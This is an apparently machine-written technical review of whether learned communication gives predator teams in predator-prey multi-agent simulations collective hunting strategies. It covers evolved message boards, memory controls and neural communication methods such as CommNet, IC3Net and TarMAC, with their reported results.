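# Learned communication in predator-prey multi-agent systems: whether shared signals produce collective strategies

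## The predator-prey task and the ways agents can signal

Predator-prey pursuit, or the pursuit problem, is a family of computer simulations in which several agents, the predators, try to catch another agent, the prey. Researchers have used it since the 1980s to study teamwork among artificial agents. The rules are short, and in most versions a lone predator fails or does badly, so the team's catches fairly directly measure how well its members coordinate.

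In much of this research, the predators learn their behaviour. Some teams also have a message channel, which lets agents send each other symbols or numbers that have no direct effect on the simulated world. When agents develop signalling through learning or evolution, without a designer assigning meanings to the messages, researchers call it emergent communication. The team then has a code, a shared mapping between situations, messages and responses.

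Predator teams that share learned signals often hunt in ways that look planned, such as splitting up to search or closing in on the prey from several sides. Some teams without a communication channel do the same, so this behavior alone doesn't show that the signals produce the strategy. Whether they do depends a good deal on which version of the task the experimenters chose.

### The original problem

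The predator-prey problem goes back to Benda, Jagannathan and Dodhiawala (1986), in *On Optimal Cooperation of Knowledge Sources*, a Boeing technical report that many later papers date to 1985. Asher, Zaroukian and Barton (2018) describe the set-up in *Adapting the Predator-Prey Game Theoretic Environment to Army Tactical Edge Scenarios*. Four predators and one prey move on a grid with edges, one square at a time and never diagonally. No agent may enter an occupied square. The prey moves at random, and the predators win when they fill the four squares around it. An algorithm steered the predators, and the experiments compared how different degrees of cooperation and control affected how efficiently they captured the prey.

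Predators trying to surround a randomly moving prey can get in each other's way. *Talking Helps* (Jim and Giles, 2000) describes an early attempt by Stephens and Merx, who sent each predator to the nearest free square beside the prey. The strategy did poorly because two predators would pick the same square and block each other. Stephens and Merx also tried central control, in which three predators passed everything they sensed to a fourth, which decided all the moves. That team succeeded in 30 test cases, but its agents took turns to move, and Jim and Giles suspected that simultaneous movement would have lowered the success rate.

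### What learning together involves

At each step, an agent receives an observation and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule for choosing that action from what it observes and remembers. In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) write the policy as π(*a* | *o*), the probability of each action *a* given an observation *o*. The agent also receives a reward, a number the designer assigns to outcomes such as touching the prey. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to raise the expected sum *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, slightly below one, gives earlier rewards more weight.

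Partial observability means that each agent sees only part of what matters for its decision. In an example from Jim and Giles, a predator wants to move south, where a teammate may or may not be blocking the square. Predators in this simulation cannot sense each other, so the two situations look identical. A policy that depends only on the current observation must treat them the same way, and will be wrong in one of them. With a message from the teammate, the predator could distinguish them. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) writes the policy with communication as π(*a* | *o*, *M*), where *M* is the set of messages received.

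If *M* only repeats what *o* already contains, the messages add nothing to what the receiver knows. But Jim and Giles point out that an agent's internal state usually stays hidden even when every position is visible, so a message about what the sender is about to do may still help.

Learning in a team is also difficult because each agent's teammates change their behaviour as they learn. Suppose a predator has learned to approach from the north because a teammate always holds the south. If the teammate then learns to go east, the same move from the same position fails. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary. Lowe and colleagues point out that this undermines experience replay, a standard reinforcement learning technique that reuses stored experience, because that experience reflects how teammates used to behave. They also analyse a toy game in which *N* agents each choose between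 two actions and earn a reward only if all choose alike. The chance that an update from a single trial points in the right direction is proportional to 0.5 to the power *N*, so it halves with every agent added.

When the prey also learns, the instability is visible in the scores. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) reports a "constant tug-of-war" in which the predators learn to cooperate and their scores rise, then the prey learns to dodge and the predators' scores fall again.

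Lowe and colleagues addressed this problem by relaxing the information limits during training only. Each agent has a critic, a component that estimates how much reward an action will bring, and the critic receives the observations and actions of the whole team. With everyone's actions included, the environment no longer appears to change as the other agents learn. After training, the critics are removed and each agent acts on its own observations.

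### Five versions of the hunt

Later researchers changed nearly every rule, and the name "predator-prey" now covers tasks with rather little in common.

Jim and Giles kept the rule that four predators must surround the prey, but made the task harder in other ways. Their 30-by-30 grid wraps around at the edges, so there are no corners to trap the prey in. All agents move simultaneously and at the same speed, and the predators do not know where their teammates are. *Learning to Ground Decentralized Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2022) uses a smaller, seven-by-seven grid, but each predator sees only the three-by-three block around it and never sees its teammates. In the Farama Foundation's *Pursuit*, a standard software version, eight pursuers hunt 30 randomly moving evaders, and each pursuer has a seven-by-seven view.

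In *Coevolution of Role-Based Cooperation in Multiagent Systems*, Yong and Miikkulainen (2009) removed the requirement to surround the prey. Three predators chase one prey on a wrap-around grid of 100 by 100 squares, and any one of them can capture it by touching it. The prey is as fast as the predators and always runs directly away from the nearest one. If they chase it as a pack, they will follow it around the grid until the limit of 150 moves, so they have to approach from different directions. Yong and Miikkulainen note that the surround versions demand exact timing over a few moves near the end, while theirs demands a division of labour over the whole chase.

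In *Learning When to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2018), the prey does not move. Predators that can see one square in each direction, or none, search a grid for it and receive a small penalty for every step until they reach it. They do not have to surround it.

Lowe and colleagues moved the chase into continuous space, where slower predators pursue a faster prey among obstacles. In the current version, Farama's *Simple Tag*, three predators gain 10 points for each collision with the prey, which loses 10. Each agent observes the others' relative positions, and the predators also observe the prey's velocity.

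Some versions of the task penalize attacking alone. In *Deep Coordination Graphs* (2019), eight hunters pursue eight prey on a ten-by-ten grid, each seeing the five-by-five block around it. Two hunters next to a prey must strike in the same step to earn 10 points, and a hunter that strikes alone receives a negative reward *p*. If a partner is in place and strikes with probability *q*, an attack is worth 10*q* + *p*(1 − *q*) on average. At *p* = −2, this is above zero only if *q* exceeds one sixth. An untrained hunter choosing evenly among its six actions (four moves, staying put, striking) strikes with probability one sixth, so attacking earns nothing on average even with a partner in position, and loses 2 points without one. The hunters learn to stop attacking, which lowers *q* further, and they no longer try the joint attack that would have earned them points.

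At that penalty, three standard methods that score each agent's actions separately earned no reward. A method that learned values for pairs of actions succeeded in every run when it linked all the hunters. Its agents exchange numbers while choosing their moves, but this is not emergent communication because the designers' algorithm fixes what the numbers mean.

Recent papers still use the joint-capture rule. In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), predators in continuous space gain points only when several touch the prey at once, and lose points otherwise. *Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a grid version that requires two predators to be within range of the prey.

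| Version | What counts as success | What the team must manage | What a teammate may know that others cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surround the prey | Predators fill all four squares around it | Reach four different squares without blocking each other | Its own position, where predators cannot see each other; also the prey's position, where views are short |
| Touch an equally fast, fleeing prey | One predator lands on the prey | Approach from different directions | Its own position, though the prey's flight gives hints |
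| Find a stationary prey | Predators reach the prey's square | Search quickly and pass on the find | Where the prey is |
| Simple tag | A predator collides with the prey | Cut off a faster runner | Its intentions only |
| Penalised lone attempts | Two or more predators strike together | Strike in the same step or hold off | Whether it is about to strike; with short views, also what lies near it |

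Much of the later disagreement comes from differences in the last column. In the stationary-prey search, the predator that finds the prey knows its location and its teammates do not, so a channel that carries this information will almost certainly help if the team learns to use it. In simple tag, every predator already sees the prey and its teammates, so predators have little to communicate except plans. A gain from messages in the search task is therefore weak evidence that signals organise an encirclement, and we can infer little from a silent team's success in simple tag about a search in which only one predator has seen the prey.

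### Explicit signals, implicit signals and stigmergy

An explicit signal is one sent over a message channel. In Jim and Giles's simulation, the predators post strings of zeros and ones on a board, and every predator reads the whole board before its next move.

Predators can also communicate through implicit signals, which are information that teammates draw from an agent's position or movement. For example, when one predator moves to the left of the prey, a teammate that sees this takes the right. In *Low-Bandwidth Communication Emerges Naturally in Multi-Agent Learning Systems*, Grupen, Lee and Selman (2020) studied predators that signal this way, with a full view of the chase and no message channel.

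Stigmergy is coordination through changes that agents cause in their environment. The biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the term to describe how a half-built nest prompts termites to keep building. In Yong and Miikkulainen's predator-prey task, the change is the prey's movement. The prey flees the nearest predator, so when it veers north, a predator waiting there can react to the turn without seeing the teammate that caused it.

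The researchers do not agree on which of these count as communication. Yong and Miikkulainen say an agent communicates only when it transmits information on purpose. They describe a team that coordinates through the prey's movements as non-communicating and call its method role-based cooperation, in which each agent plays a fixed part and needs no messages. Grupen and colleagues count mutual adjustment of position as low-bandwidth communication. They place ants' pheromone trails on the same spectrum as human language, while granting that ants lay the trails by reflex. The two groups could disagree about whether predators in the same silent hunt had communicated, so some of the dispute about whether coordination needs communication comes from how they define the term.

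The models first borrowed from ecologists' equations for how animal populations rise and fall, and later from how animals hunt. Grupen and colleagues' survey of field studies describes wolves and dolphins that call to locate prey but fall silent during the hunt, when each animal adjusts its position to those of the others. Reef fish such as groupers signal with body shakes, and lions and chimpanzees coordinate their movements through gesture and posture. The wolves' behavior fits the table above fairly well, since they call while the prey's location is uncertain and rely on sight once the chase begins.

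### How a team acquires a code

Predators can observe the movements of any teammate they can see, but a message means nothing until its sender and receiver have established how to use it. Researchers have achieved this in three ways.

Evolutionary methods select whole policies. In Jim and Giles's study, each policy is a string of bits that specifies which way to move and what to post next for every combination of the prey's distance, its direction and the contents of the message board. A genetic algorithm tests many such strings in the hunt, keeps the better ones, and recombines and mutates them. Predators don't learn during their lifetimes. Since all the predators in a team carry the same string, selection tests how they post messages together with how they respond to them. The drawback is a large search space, because the string grows exponentially with the length of the messages and the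 number of predators.

An agent that learns by trial and error treats sending a message like any other action. If a high reward follows, the agent becomes more likely to send that message in similar circumstances. But the reward also depends on what the receiver does. Lowe and colleagues showed this with a speaker that knows which of three coloured landmarks is the target and a listener that must travel there. If the speaker names the right colour but the listener goes the wrong way, the speaker is penalised for a correct message. Under a standard training method, the speaker ended up repeating one utterance, and the listener learned to ignore it and moved to the middle of the landmarks. The listener reached the target 32.0% of the time, compared with 84.0% when the agents were trained using critics that had information about both of them.

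Error signals passed back through the channel guide the sender much more precisely than reward, which indicates only that the hunt went badly. The messages here are lists of continuous numbers, and during training the sender's and receiver's neural networks form one connected calculation. When the receiver's action turns out badly, the training procedure can work backwards through the message and compute how a slight change in each number would have altered the receiver's choice. The sender then learns in which direction to adjust its message. This doesn't work when the message is a plain choice between two symbols, because there is no slightly different choice to try. Singh and colleagues' system, IC3Net, therefore combines two methods. It uses error signals to train the contents of messages and reward to train the gate, the part of an agent that decides at each step whether to send a message.

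## The view that signals make the strategy: predators with a shared message board

If learned signals can produce a collective strategy, a team that fails without communication should succeed once its members can post messages. Jim and Giles observed this in predators that had to surround a prey, and their experiment is the clearest early case for the view. The predators have no memory or assigned roles and cannot see one another, so their coordination has few possible sources other than the message board.

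### What the predators sense and do

Each predator senses its distance from the prey as 0, 1, 2 or "3 or more" squares and the prey's direction as one of eight sectors, which makes 32 possible observations. All but 13 of the grid's 900 squares fall into the "3 or more" band, so for most of the chase a predator can sense only the prey's approximate direction. It also reads the message board, then chooses a move and a new string to post. It can move north, south, east or west but cannot choose to stay put. If two or more agents try to enter the same square, none of them moves.

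Jim and Giles varied the length of the strings from zero bits (no communication) to two bits. They used two kinds of prey. The random prey picks a new direction at every step, so it tends to stay in the same area. The straight-running prey picks one direction at the start and keeps to it. Since all the agents move at the same speed, a predator directly behind this prey never closes the gap, so another predator has to get in front of it. Haynes and Sen had earlier failed to evolve predators that caught such a prey reliably, even though their predators could move more often than the prey.

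The genetic algorithm scored each candidate policy on 100 hunts of up to 5,000 steps. A team that never caught the prey scored less than 1, with some credit for staying close and blocking the prey's path. A team that caught it in only some hunts scored one point per capture, and a team that caught it in every hunt scored 100 plus 10,000 divided by its average capture time. The formula gave no points for posting messages, so selection could favour a way of signalling only for its effect on the hunt.

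### Four predators as one machine

Jim and Giles showed that a team with a message board is equivalent to a single Mealy machine, an abstract device with a finite number of states. Its current state and the input it receives together determine its output and its next state. A vending machine works roughly like this, because the amount you have already paid and the coin you insert determine whether a drink comes out and what balance remains.

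The team fits this description because each predator's policy works as a fixed lookup table. If the board contains *B* at some step and the four predators sense *o*₁ to *o*₄, predator 1 looks up (*o*₁, *B*) and finds a move and a string, and the others do the same with their own observations. The four strings, placed side by side, become the next board, so both the moves and the next board depend only on *B* and the four observations. The board is therefore the state of the machine, the observations are its input and the moves are its output.

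A silent team's board is always empty, so the team has only one state and reacts only to the present. With messages, something that one predator senses can change its string, which changes the next board and can change the strings that follow. An event can then affect the team's moves many steps later, although no predator remembers anything. In Jim and Giles's best one-bit team, a predator with the prey one square to its south moves south when the board reads 1001 and west when it reads 0111.

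The board can also help a predator that cannot tell whether a teammate is blocking its way. Suppose the prey is two squares south of predator 1. If predator 0 is between them, the prey is one square south of predator 0. Both predators sense the prey, so a message that depends on predator 0's view of it gives predator 1 a clue to predator 0's position. Predator 1's table can then hold different moves for the same view of the prey, such as south for one message and around the side for another.

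A predator's string will usually convey only part of what the predator senses. Distinguishing all 32 possibilities would take five bits, and Jim and Giles never allowed more than two. The string is also one step old when predators read it, but because a predator chooses its string and its move together, the string can reflect where the predator is about to go.

### What a larger language costs

With four predators and strings of length *l*, the board has 2^(4*l*) possible contents: 1 for silent predators, 16 for one-bit strings and 256 for two-bit strings. The policy table needs an entry for each of these combined with each of the 32 observations, and an entry takes two bits for the move and *l* bits for the next string. The length of the genome in bits is therefore

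(2 + *l*) × 32 × 2^(4*l*).

The genome is 64 bits long for silent predators, 1,536 for predators with one-bit strings and 32,768 for those with two-bit strings. A third bit would make it 655,360. Jim and Giles used larger populations for the longer genomes, with 100 candidates for the silent predators and 800 for the two-bit ones. A generation therefore took 10,000 hunts for silent predators and 80,000 for two-bit predators.

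To reduce the computation, they tried taking predators that had already evolved with short strings, lengthening the strings by one bit and letting evolution continue. They filled in the larger table so that these predators at first behaved exactly as before. The new entries covered boards that would occur only when mutation or recombination produced predators that posted new strings. These evolved predators made up half the population, and the other half started from random genomes, which supplied fresh material for recombination.

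### What the predators achieved

Predators with messages caught both kinds of prey in every trial. One bit was enough against the random prey, and the best two-bit teams were about as fast as the best one-bit team. Against the straight-running prey, two bits gave faster captures than one. Teams grown from shorter strings performed about as well as teams that evolved with the full string length from the start, and they took far fewer generations to reach that level, even counting those spent on the shorter strings.

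Jim and Giles also recorded which board contents occurred during hunts. The last two columns show averages for the best teams over ten runs of the genetic algorithm.

| Team | Possible board contents | Genome length (bits) | Board contents used, random prey | Board contents used, straight-running prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 1 | 64 | 1 | 1 |
| One bit, from scratch | 16 | 1,536 | 12 | 16 |
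| One bit, grown from silence | 16 | 1,536 | 8 | 16 |
| Two bits, from scratch | 256 | 32,768 | 12 | 252 |
| Two bits, grown from one | 256 | 32,768 | 8 | 87 |

The figures fit the capture times rather well. Against the straight-running prey, one-bit teams used all 16 states, and a second bit helped them capture the prey faster. Against the random prey, they left some states unused, and a second bit did not clearly help.

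But the number of states a team uses is a poor measure of how elaborate its strategy is. The grown two-bit teams did about as well with 87 states as the others did with 252, so most of the extra states probably contributed little. Jim and Giles suggest that the grown teams had to work with few states at first, and began using new ones only when this improved the hunt or at least did no harm. In all the best machines, many different situations led back to the all-zero board on which every hunt begins.

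### What the comparison with silence proves

The silent predators had the same sensors, moves and prey as those with the message board, so the board accounts for the difference in performance. The evolutionary search for silent strategies used a smaller population, but it also had far fewer possibilities to cover. Every search continued until 200 generations had passed without improvement, so it seems unlikely that the silent teams did worse because evolution stopped too soon.

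The comparison also shows that the predators acted on the messages. A string on the board does not affect the prey or block anyone's movement, so it can speed up a capture only by changing what some predator does. This holds even though Jim and Giles could not work out what the symbols meant and could only estimate how many meanings each might carry.

Evolution selected these predators' moves and message strings together, so they had no separate strategy that the messages merely helped them carry out. This is about as close as an experiment can come to making signals and strategy the same thing. Jim and Giles conclude that, in practice, such a language cannot be transferred to another problem unless the strategy can be transferred too.

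*Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) also reports that messages matter more to learning predators when the task is harder. Four predators hunt two moving prey on a seven-by-seven grid. The team gains 20 points for a joint capture and loses points when a predator attempts a capture alone. With a 2-point penalty, the team could manage without messages. With a 3-point penalty, only teams with messages solved the task. Messages also changed how the predators hunted, since those with messages stayed close together while those without eventually drifted apart.

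### Other explanations for the gain

The silent predators lacked information about their teammates, had no memory, and had no way to break a stalemate. The message board supplied all three.

The stalemates come from the fixed tables. A silent predator that sees the same thing twice makes the same move twice, even if a teammate blocked it the first time. The straight-running prey also follows a fixed rule, so if the five agents return to an earlier arrangement, they repeat the same moves until time runs out. A randomly moving prey disturbs this pattern by itself. A changing board could disturb it too, even if the strings carried no useful information about anyone's position.

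In *Learning Communication for Multi-agent Systems*, Giles and Jim (2003) evolved silent predators that did reasonably well against prey that moved randomly, but none could reliably catch prey that ran in a straight line. They then wrote three silent strategies by hand and gave the predators a small chance of making a random move at each step. In the simplest strategy, each predator heads for the prey. In the second, the designers assign each predator one side of the prey at the start. The third adds a counter that tracks how long the prey has been running in the same direction, so the predators can aim ahead of it.

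Adding random moves let these teams catch the prey every time, when they had often failed before. The team with assigned sides and a counter was the fastest of the three against the straight-running prey. So a silent team can catch this prey, and the evolved silent predators failed because they had few other means of catching it. The hand-written teams' perfect record is less impressive, though, because they had up to 50,000 steps per hunt, ten times as many as the evolved teams.

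The evolved predators with messages were faster than all the hand-written teams. This is better evidence for the value of the board than the comparison with silence, because the best silent team now had roles, a simple memory and a way to break stalemates. It isn't proof, because a hand-written strategy is only the best its designers thought of, and evolution might have found a better silent strategy if it could have used random moves and a counter.

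### A shared board or a private notebook

Memory is harder to separate from communication, because a predator reads its own last string on the board along with those of its teammates. *Learning Policies with External Memory* (Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling) shows how much a lone agent can gain from reading what it wrote earlier, without any communication between agents. In one problem, a cart has to travel back and forth between a loading point and an unloading point but cannot sense whether it is loaded, so in the squares between them it cannot tell which way to go. A policy with no memory of its own solves the problem if the cart can set a single external bit at one end and clear it at the other.

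Jim and Giles's predators could have used the board in the same way, and the Mealy machine argument does not rule this out. If each predator could read only its own last string, and each string were one bit long, the four private bits would still have 16 combinations, and the team would still be a Mealy machine with up to 16 states. But one predator's bit could not change another predator's move. Jim and Giles did not include a team like this, which would be the right comparison for testing whether sharing matters and would need a genome of only 192 bits.

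More recent experiments on other tasks include this control. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four language-model agents a shared store for their notes without telling them that others could read it. Two of the agents each held half of a calculation and needed the other's result. Both submitted the correct answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 in a second, independently built version. When the researchers instead gave each agent a private store with the same interface, the number fell to 0 of 50 in both versions. The result is easy to interpret because an agent cannot get its partner's half from its own notes, however good they are.

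Predators are a less clear case, since they can learn something about their teammates by watching the prey. A closer comparison may be the corridor task that *SRMT* (Sagirova, Kuratov and Burtsev, 2025) uses to compare shared and private memory. Two agents start in rooms at opposite ends of a narrow corridor, and each has to reach the other's room without blocking the way. When the agents earned rewards for moving towards their goals, both arrived in every run with shared memory and in 70% of runs with private memory. When every move carried a penalty, both arrived in 80% of runs with shared memory and 30% with private memory, with large differences between runs. When only arrival earned a reward, both kinds of team succeeded every time. A different design with private memory also matched the shared one under the first reward, so agents can sometimes settle who goes first without exchanging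 anything.

The same researchers tested a maze in which a stationary agent knows whether a moving agent should turn left or right. The moving agent reached the goal in 90% of attempts with shared memory and 40% with private memory, no better than guessing. Sharing matters most when a teammate has information the agent cannot get any other way.

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) separates the effects of messages and private notes in another setting, by removing one or the other from language-model agents that work together. In both models tested, removing the messages hurt coordination more than any other change, while the effect of removing the notes depended on the model. The agents used their messages to agree on what to do together, who should do it and when. None of this shows how Jim and Giles's predators divided the board between notes and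 messages, but it does make it plausible that sharing helped them beyond any benefit from the notes.

### If the predators could see each other

Jim and Giles chose to hide the predators from one another, which creates much of the need for messages. If predator 1 could see predator 0 to its south, it could tell apart the two situations in their example. The experiment shows that messages can replace missing information about teammates, but not whether predators that already have this information would gain from a message board.

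If each predator in this kind of simulation sensed its three teammates as coarsely as it senses the prey, the number of possible observations would rise from 32 to 32⁴, or about a million. A silent policy would then need a genome of about two million bits, compared with 1,536 for predators with one-bit messages. Jim and Giles give this as a reason for letting agents communicate, because learning is slow when a designer supplies too much information, and agents that learn what to tell each other can pass on only the part that matters. The argument is strongest for policies stored as tables, since a neural network can take in a teammate's position as two extra numbers.

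*Evolution of a Communication Code in Cooperative Tasks* (Rawal, Rajagopalan and colleagues, 2012) compared receiving messages from a partner with seeing it, using predators controlled by neural networks. Two predators chase a prey that flees from the nearer one at three quarters of their speed, and either can catch it by touching it. Each predator always senses the prey. In one version, it also receives a number from its partner at every step, and in the other it senses its partner's position instead. The pairs with messages did slightly better on average over five runs.

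That is mild evidence in favour of messages, but the task demands less teamwork than surrounding a prey, since a single predator can eventually catch a slower animal. Yong and Miikkulainen used the same kind of grid with a faster prey and concluded that their predators needed no messages. The comparison by Rawal and colleagues also doesn't separate the effect of communication from that of memory. Their networks retain nothing from one step to the next, but a predator's message can depend on the one it has just received. Two partners can therefore preserve information by passing it back and forth, so the messages may have helped partly by giving them a memory.

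## Messages learned by neural networks: averaging, gating and addressing

Jim and Giles stopped at two-bit strings because each extra bit multiplied the size of the policy that evolution had to search. Neural networks avoid this problem because they don't need a separate table entry for every combination of observation and message. From 2016, researchers used them to build agents that send each other long lists of numbers and learn what to put in them. This work produced the strongest predator-prey evidence that messages help, although later attempts to repeat one of the main experiments have given much weaker results.

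### Training the sender through the receiver

Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared learning a code by trial and error with learning it from error signals passed back through the channel. In RIAL, their trial-and-error method, the sender gets no reward for a correct message if the receiver misreads it, a weakness shared by Lowe and colleagues' speaker and listener.

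In DIAL, the alternative, agents send real numbers during training so that error signals can reach the sender. The sender outputs a number *m*, and the system adds random noise to it and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. After training, the receiver gets a bit instead, which is 1 if *m* is above zero and 0 otherwise.

Foerster and colleagues found the noise essential for good performance. With their standard deviation of 2, a message of 1 falls below zero about 31% of the time, while a message of 6 does so about once in 700 times. A message is therefore reliable only if the sender moves *m* well away from zero, and reducing it to a single bit then loses very little.

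DIAL also needs fewer outputs than RIAL for a large vocabulary. RIAL needs one output for each possible message, so 256 messages require 256 outputs, while DIAL needs one per bit, or eight. Foerster and colleagues tested both methods on riddles and image tasks rather than predator-prey tasks, but the later predator-prey systems also train the sender through the receiver.

### Averaging what the team knows

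CommNet, which Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, introduced in the same year, keeps real-valued messages even after training. Each agent has a hidden state, a list of numbers that its network computes from what the agent has observed and received. The agents broadcast these lists, and agent *j* receives the average of the others':

*c*ⱼ = (1 / (*J* − 1)) Σ *h*ₖ, summed over every teammate *k* ≠ *j*,

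where *J* is the number of agents and *h*ₖ is the hidden state of agent *k*. An average has the same length however many agents contribute to it, so agents can join or leave without any change to the network. But the receiver cannot tell who contributed what.

One test resembles surrounding a prey, where four predators must each take a different side. The experimenters draw five agents at random from a pool of 500, and each agent pulls one of five levers, knowing only its own identity number. The team scores best if all five pull different levers. After training by reward, agents with messages covered 94% of the levers and silent agents covered 59%. Pulling levers at random would cover about 67%, so the silent agents were a weak comparison, but 94% is still far above chance.

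In another test, cars that could see only a short distance had to cross a junction without colliding. Messages cut the share of failed runs from 9.4% to 1.6% in the best version of the system, and they helped more when the cars could see less. Many of the messages were close to zero, so the agents often seemed to stay silent. Sukhbaatar and colleagues suggest that this may result from broadcasting, because agents cannot understand any message if they all send one at once.

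The same difficulty would arise in a hunt if only one of ten predators saw the prey. Its message would make up a ninth of what each teammate receives, and the rest would come from eight predators that had seen nothing.

### IC3Net: a gate and individual rewards

IC3Net, the system by Singh and colleagues, keeps CommNet's average but lets each agent decide whether to contribute to it. All the agents run copies of the same network, an LSTM, which carries a memory from one step to the next. Leaving out a second memory list that the agents never send, the updates for agent *j* are:

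- gate: *g*ⱼ(*t*+1) = *f*(*h*ⱼ(*t*)), which is 1 (send) or 0 (stay silent)
- hidden state: *h*ⱼ(*t*+1) = LSTM(*e*(*o*ⱼ(*t*)) + *c*ⱼ(*t*), *h*ⱼ(*t*))
- incoming message: *c*ⱼ(*t*+1) = (1 / (*J* − 1)) *W* Σ *g*ₖ(*t*+1) *h*ₖ(*t*+1), summed over *k* ≠ *j*
- move: *a*ⱼ(*t*) drawn from π(*h*ⱼ(*t*))

Here *o*ⱼ is the agent's observation, *e* turns it into a list of numbers, and *W* is a set of learned weights.

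Suppose there are three predators, A, B and C, and the prey comes into A's view at step *t*. A's new hidden state, *h*(*t*+1), reflects the sighting, while those of B and C reflect only empty squares. Whether A sends this state depends on its gate, which A computed from its previous hidden state, before it saw the prey. If the gate is closed, A has to wait a step to share the sighting.

If A's gate is open, B receives *W* times half the sum of whatever A and C send. If C's gate is also open, this message blends A's sighting with C's empty squares. If C's gate is closed, B receives only a half-strength copy of A's state, which should be easier to use. At the next step, B combines the message with its own new observation, updates its hidden state and moves. By then A has already made one move towards the prey, so B reacts one move later than A.

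IC3Net also trains each predator on its own reward, whereas CommNet trains every agent on the team's average, so that a predator that searches well gets the same feedback as one that wanders. In IC3Net, a predator receives −0.05 for every step until it reaches the prey. In the setting that Singh and colleagues call mixed, it then receives 0.05 per step, however many teammates have arrived. This reward shrinks as more predators reach the prey in the competitive setting and grows in the cooperative one.

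### What the gate and the rewards contributed

Singh and colleagues measured how many steps a team took to get all its predators to a stationary prey. They capped hunts at 20, 40 or 80 steps, depending on grid size. The figures below are for the mixed setting, and most are averages over five training runs.

| Team | 5×5 grid, 3 predators | 10×10 grid, 5 predators | 20×20 grid, 10 predators |
|---|---|---|---|
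| Silent, shared reward | 16.4 | 28.0 | 77.4 |
| Silent, individual rewards | 16.5 | 28.1 | 75.0 |
| CommNet: always sends, shared reward | 9.1 | 13.1 | 76.5 |
| Always sends, individual rewards | not reported | not reported | 50.2 |
| IC3Net: learned gate, individual rewards | 8.9 | 13.0 | 52.4 |

On the two smaller grids, messages roughly halved the time, and CommNet did almost as well as IC3Net. On the largest grid, CommNet was no better than the silent team with individual rewards, while IC3Net was more than 20 steps faster than both. The gate may not explain IC3Net's advantage over CommNet, because the two also differ in their rewards.

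An experiment in the appendix to the paper separates the effect of the gate from that of the individual rewards. When Singh and colleagues fixed the gate open and kept the individual rewards, the team took 50.2 steps, slightly fewer than with the learned gate, though the difference is well within the variation between runs. So the gate explains none of the improvement over CommNet. This isn't very surprising, because a predator in the mixed setting gets no reward for helping a teammate, so it can learn little from its own reward about when to send. The gate matters more when agents' interests conflict. For example, a prey with access to the channel learned to stay silent.

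Individual rewards alone did not produce the improvement either, since the silent team that had them still took 75.0 steps. The drop from 75.0 to 50.2 steps is the best evidence in the table that messages helped, because both teams had the same rewards and only one could communicate.

When CommNet failed on the large grid, Singh and colleagues saw its predators gather at one point and then explore together from there. The messages apparently did lead to a collective strategy, but it was a poor way to search. CommNet also did poorly when ten units had to find a motionless enemy in the strategy game *StarCraft*. It succeeded in 9.2% of games, compared with 18.0% for silent teams with a shared reward and 64.2% for IC3Net, although IC3Net's results varied widely between runs.

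The type of reward mattered here too. In the cooperative version of the hunt on the 20×20 grid, CommNet teams earned 20.0 on average and IC3Net teams 21.1, while the better silent team earned 5.8. An averaging channel can therefore work with ten predators on a large grid, at least when each arrival at the prey noticeably changes the shared reward.

### Addressing particular teammates

Averaging gives every message the same weight, even if it is useless to the receiver. *TarMAC* (Das, Gervet and colleagues, 2019) replaced averaging with attention, which gives more weight to messages that match the receiver's needs.

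Each message has two parts, a signature *k* of 16 numbers and a value *v* that carries the content. The receiver computes a query *q*, also 16 numbers long, from its own hidden state. It then multiplies *q* and *k* number by number, adds up the products and divides by the square root of 16 to get a score *s* for each message. The weight of message *i* is

α*ᵢ* = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*s*ₖ), summed over all messages,

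and the receiver takes in the weighted sum of the values. If one of ten messages scores 4 and the others score 0, the high-scoring message gets 86% of the weight. A plain average would give it 10%.

The sender's signature in effect describes the kind of agent the message would be useful to, rather than naming a recipient. Das and colleagues illustrate this with agents that search an image for coloured targets. When one agent moved over a blue shape, a teammate looking for blue gave that agent's message a high weight and later reached the blue target.

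Attention weights are never exactly zero, so a little of every message gets through. Das and colleagues therefore combined TarMAC with IC3Net's gate for the mixed hunt. On the 20×20 grid, this team took 41.7 steps, and 35.6 when the predators exchanged messages twice before each move. Gains were slight on the smaller grids, with 8.3 steps on the 5×5 grid and 12.7 on the 10×10 grid. These are averages over three runs. The IC3Net and CommNet figures used for comparison here repeat those of Singh and colleagues exactly, so they are not an independent check.

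*Learning Attentional Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Jiang and Lu, 2018) presents ATOC, a system in which "attention" refers instead to deciding when to communicate. Every 15 steps, each agent's attention unit estimates whether communicating with its neighbours would help. If so, the agent forms a group with a limited number of teammates within view, mainly the nearest ones. Another network combines the group's hidden states and returns a separate result to each member. To train the attention unit, Jiang and Lu estimate the value of the group's actions after communication and compare it with the estimated value of the actions its members would have taken alone.

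In the hunt used to test ATOC, 60 slower predators chase 20 faster prey, and a predator earns 10 points each time it hits one. Each agent observes only the five nearest predators and three nearest prey. ATOC's scores settled after about 1,000 episodes of training and CommNet's after about 2,500. Against prey trained with other methods, ATOC predators also scored higher than those methods' own predators.

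Jiang and Lu tested trained ATOC agents with communication switched off in two tasks, but did not report this test for predator-prey. In the first task, 50 agents had to spread out over 50 landmarks, and switching off communication cut the share of occupied landmarks from 92% to 40%. In the second, agents pushed a heavy ball to a target, and their score fell only from 0.95 to 0.86. Agents trained without communication scored 0.50, so much of the benefit in the ball task came from communicating during training.

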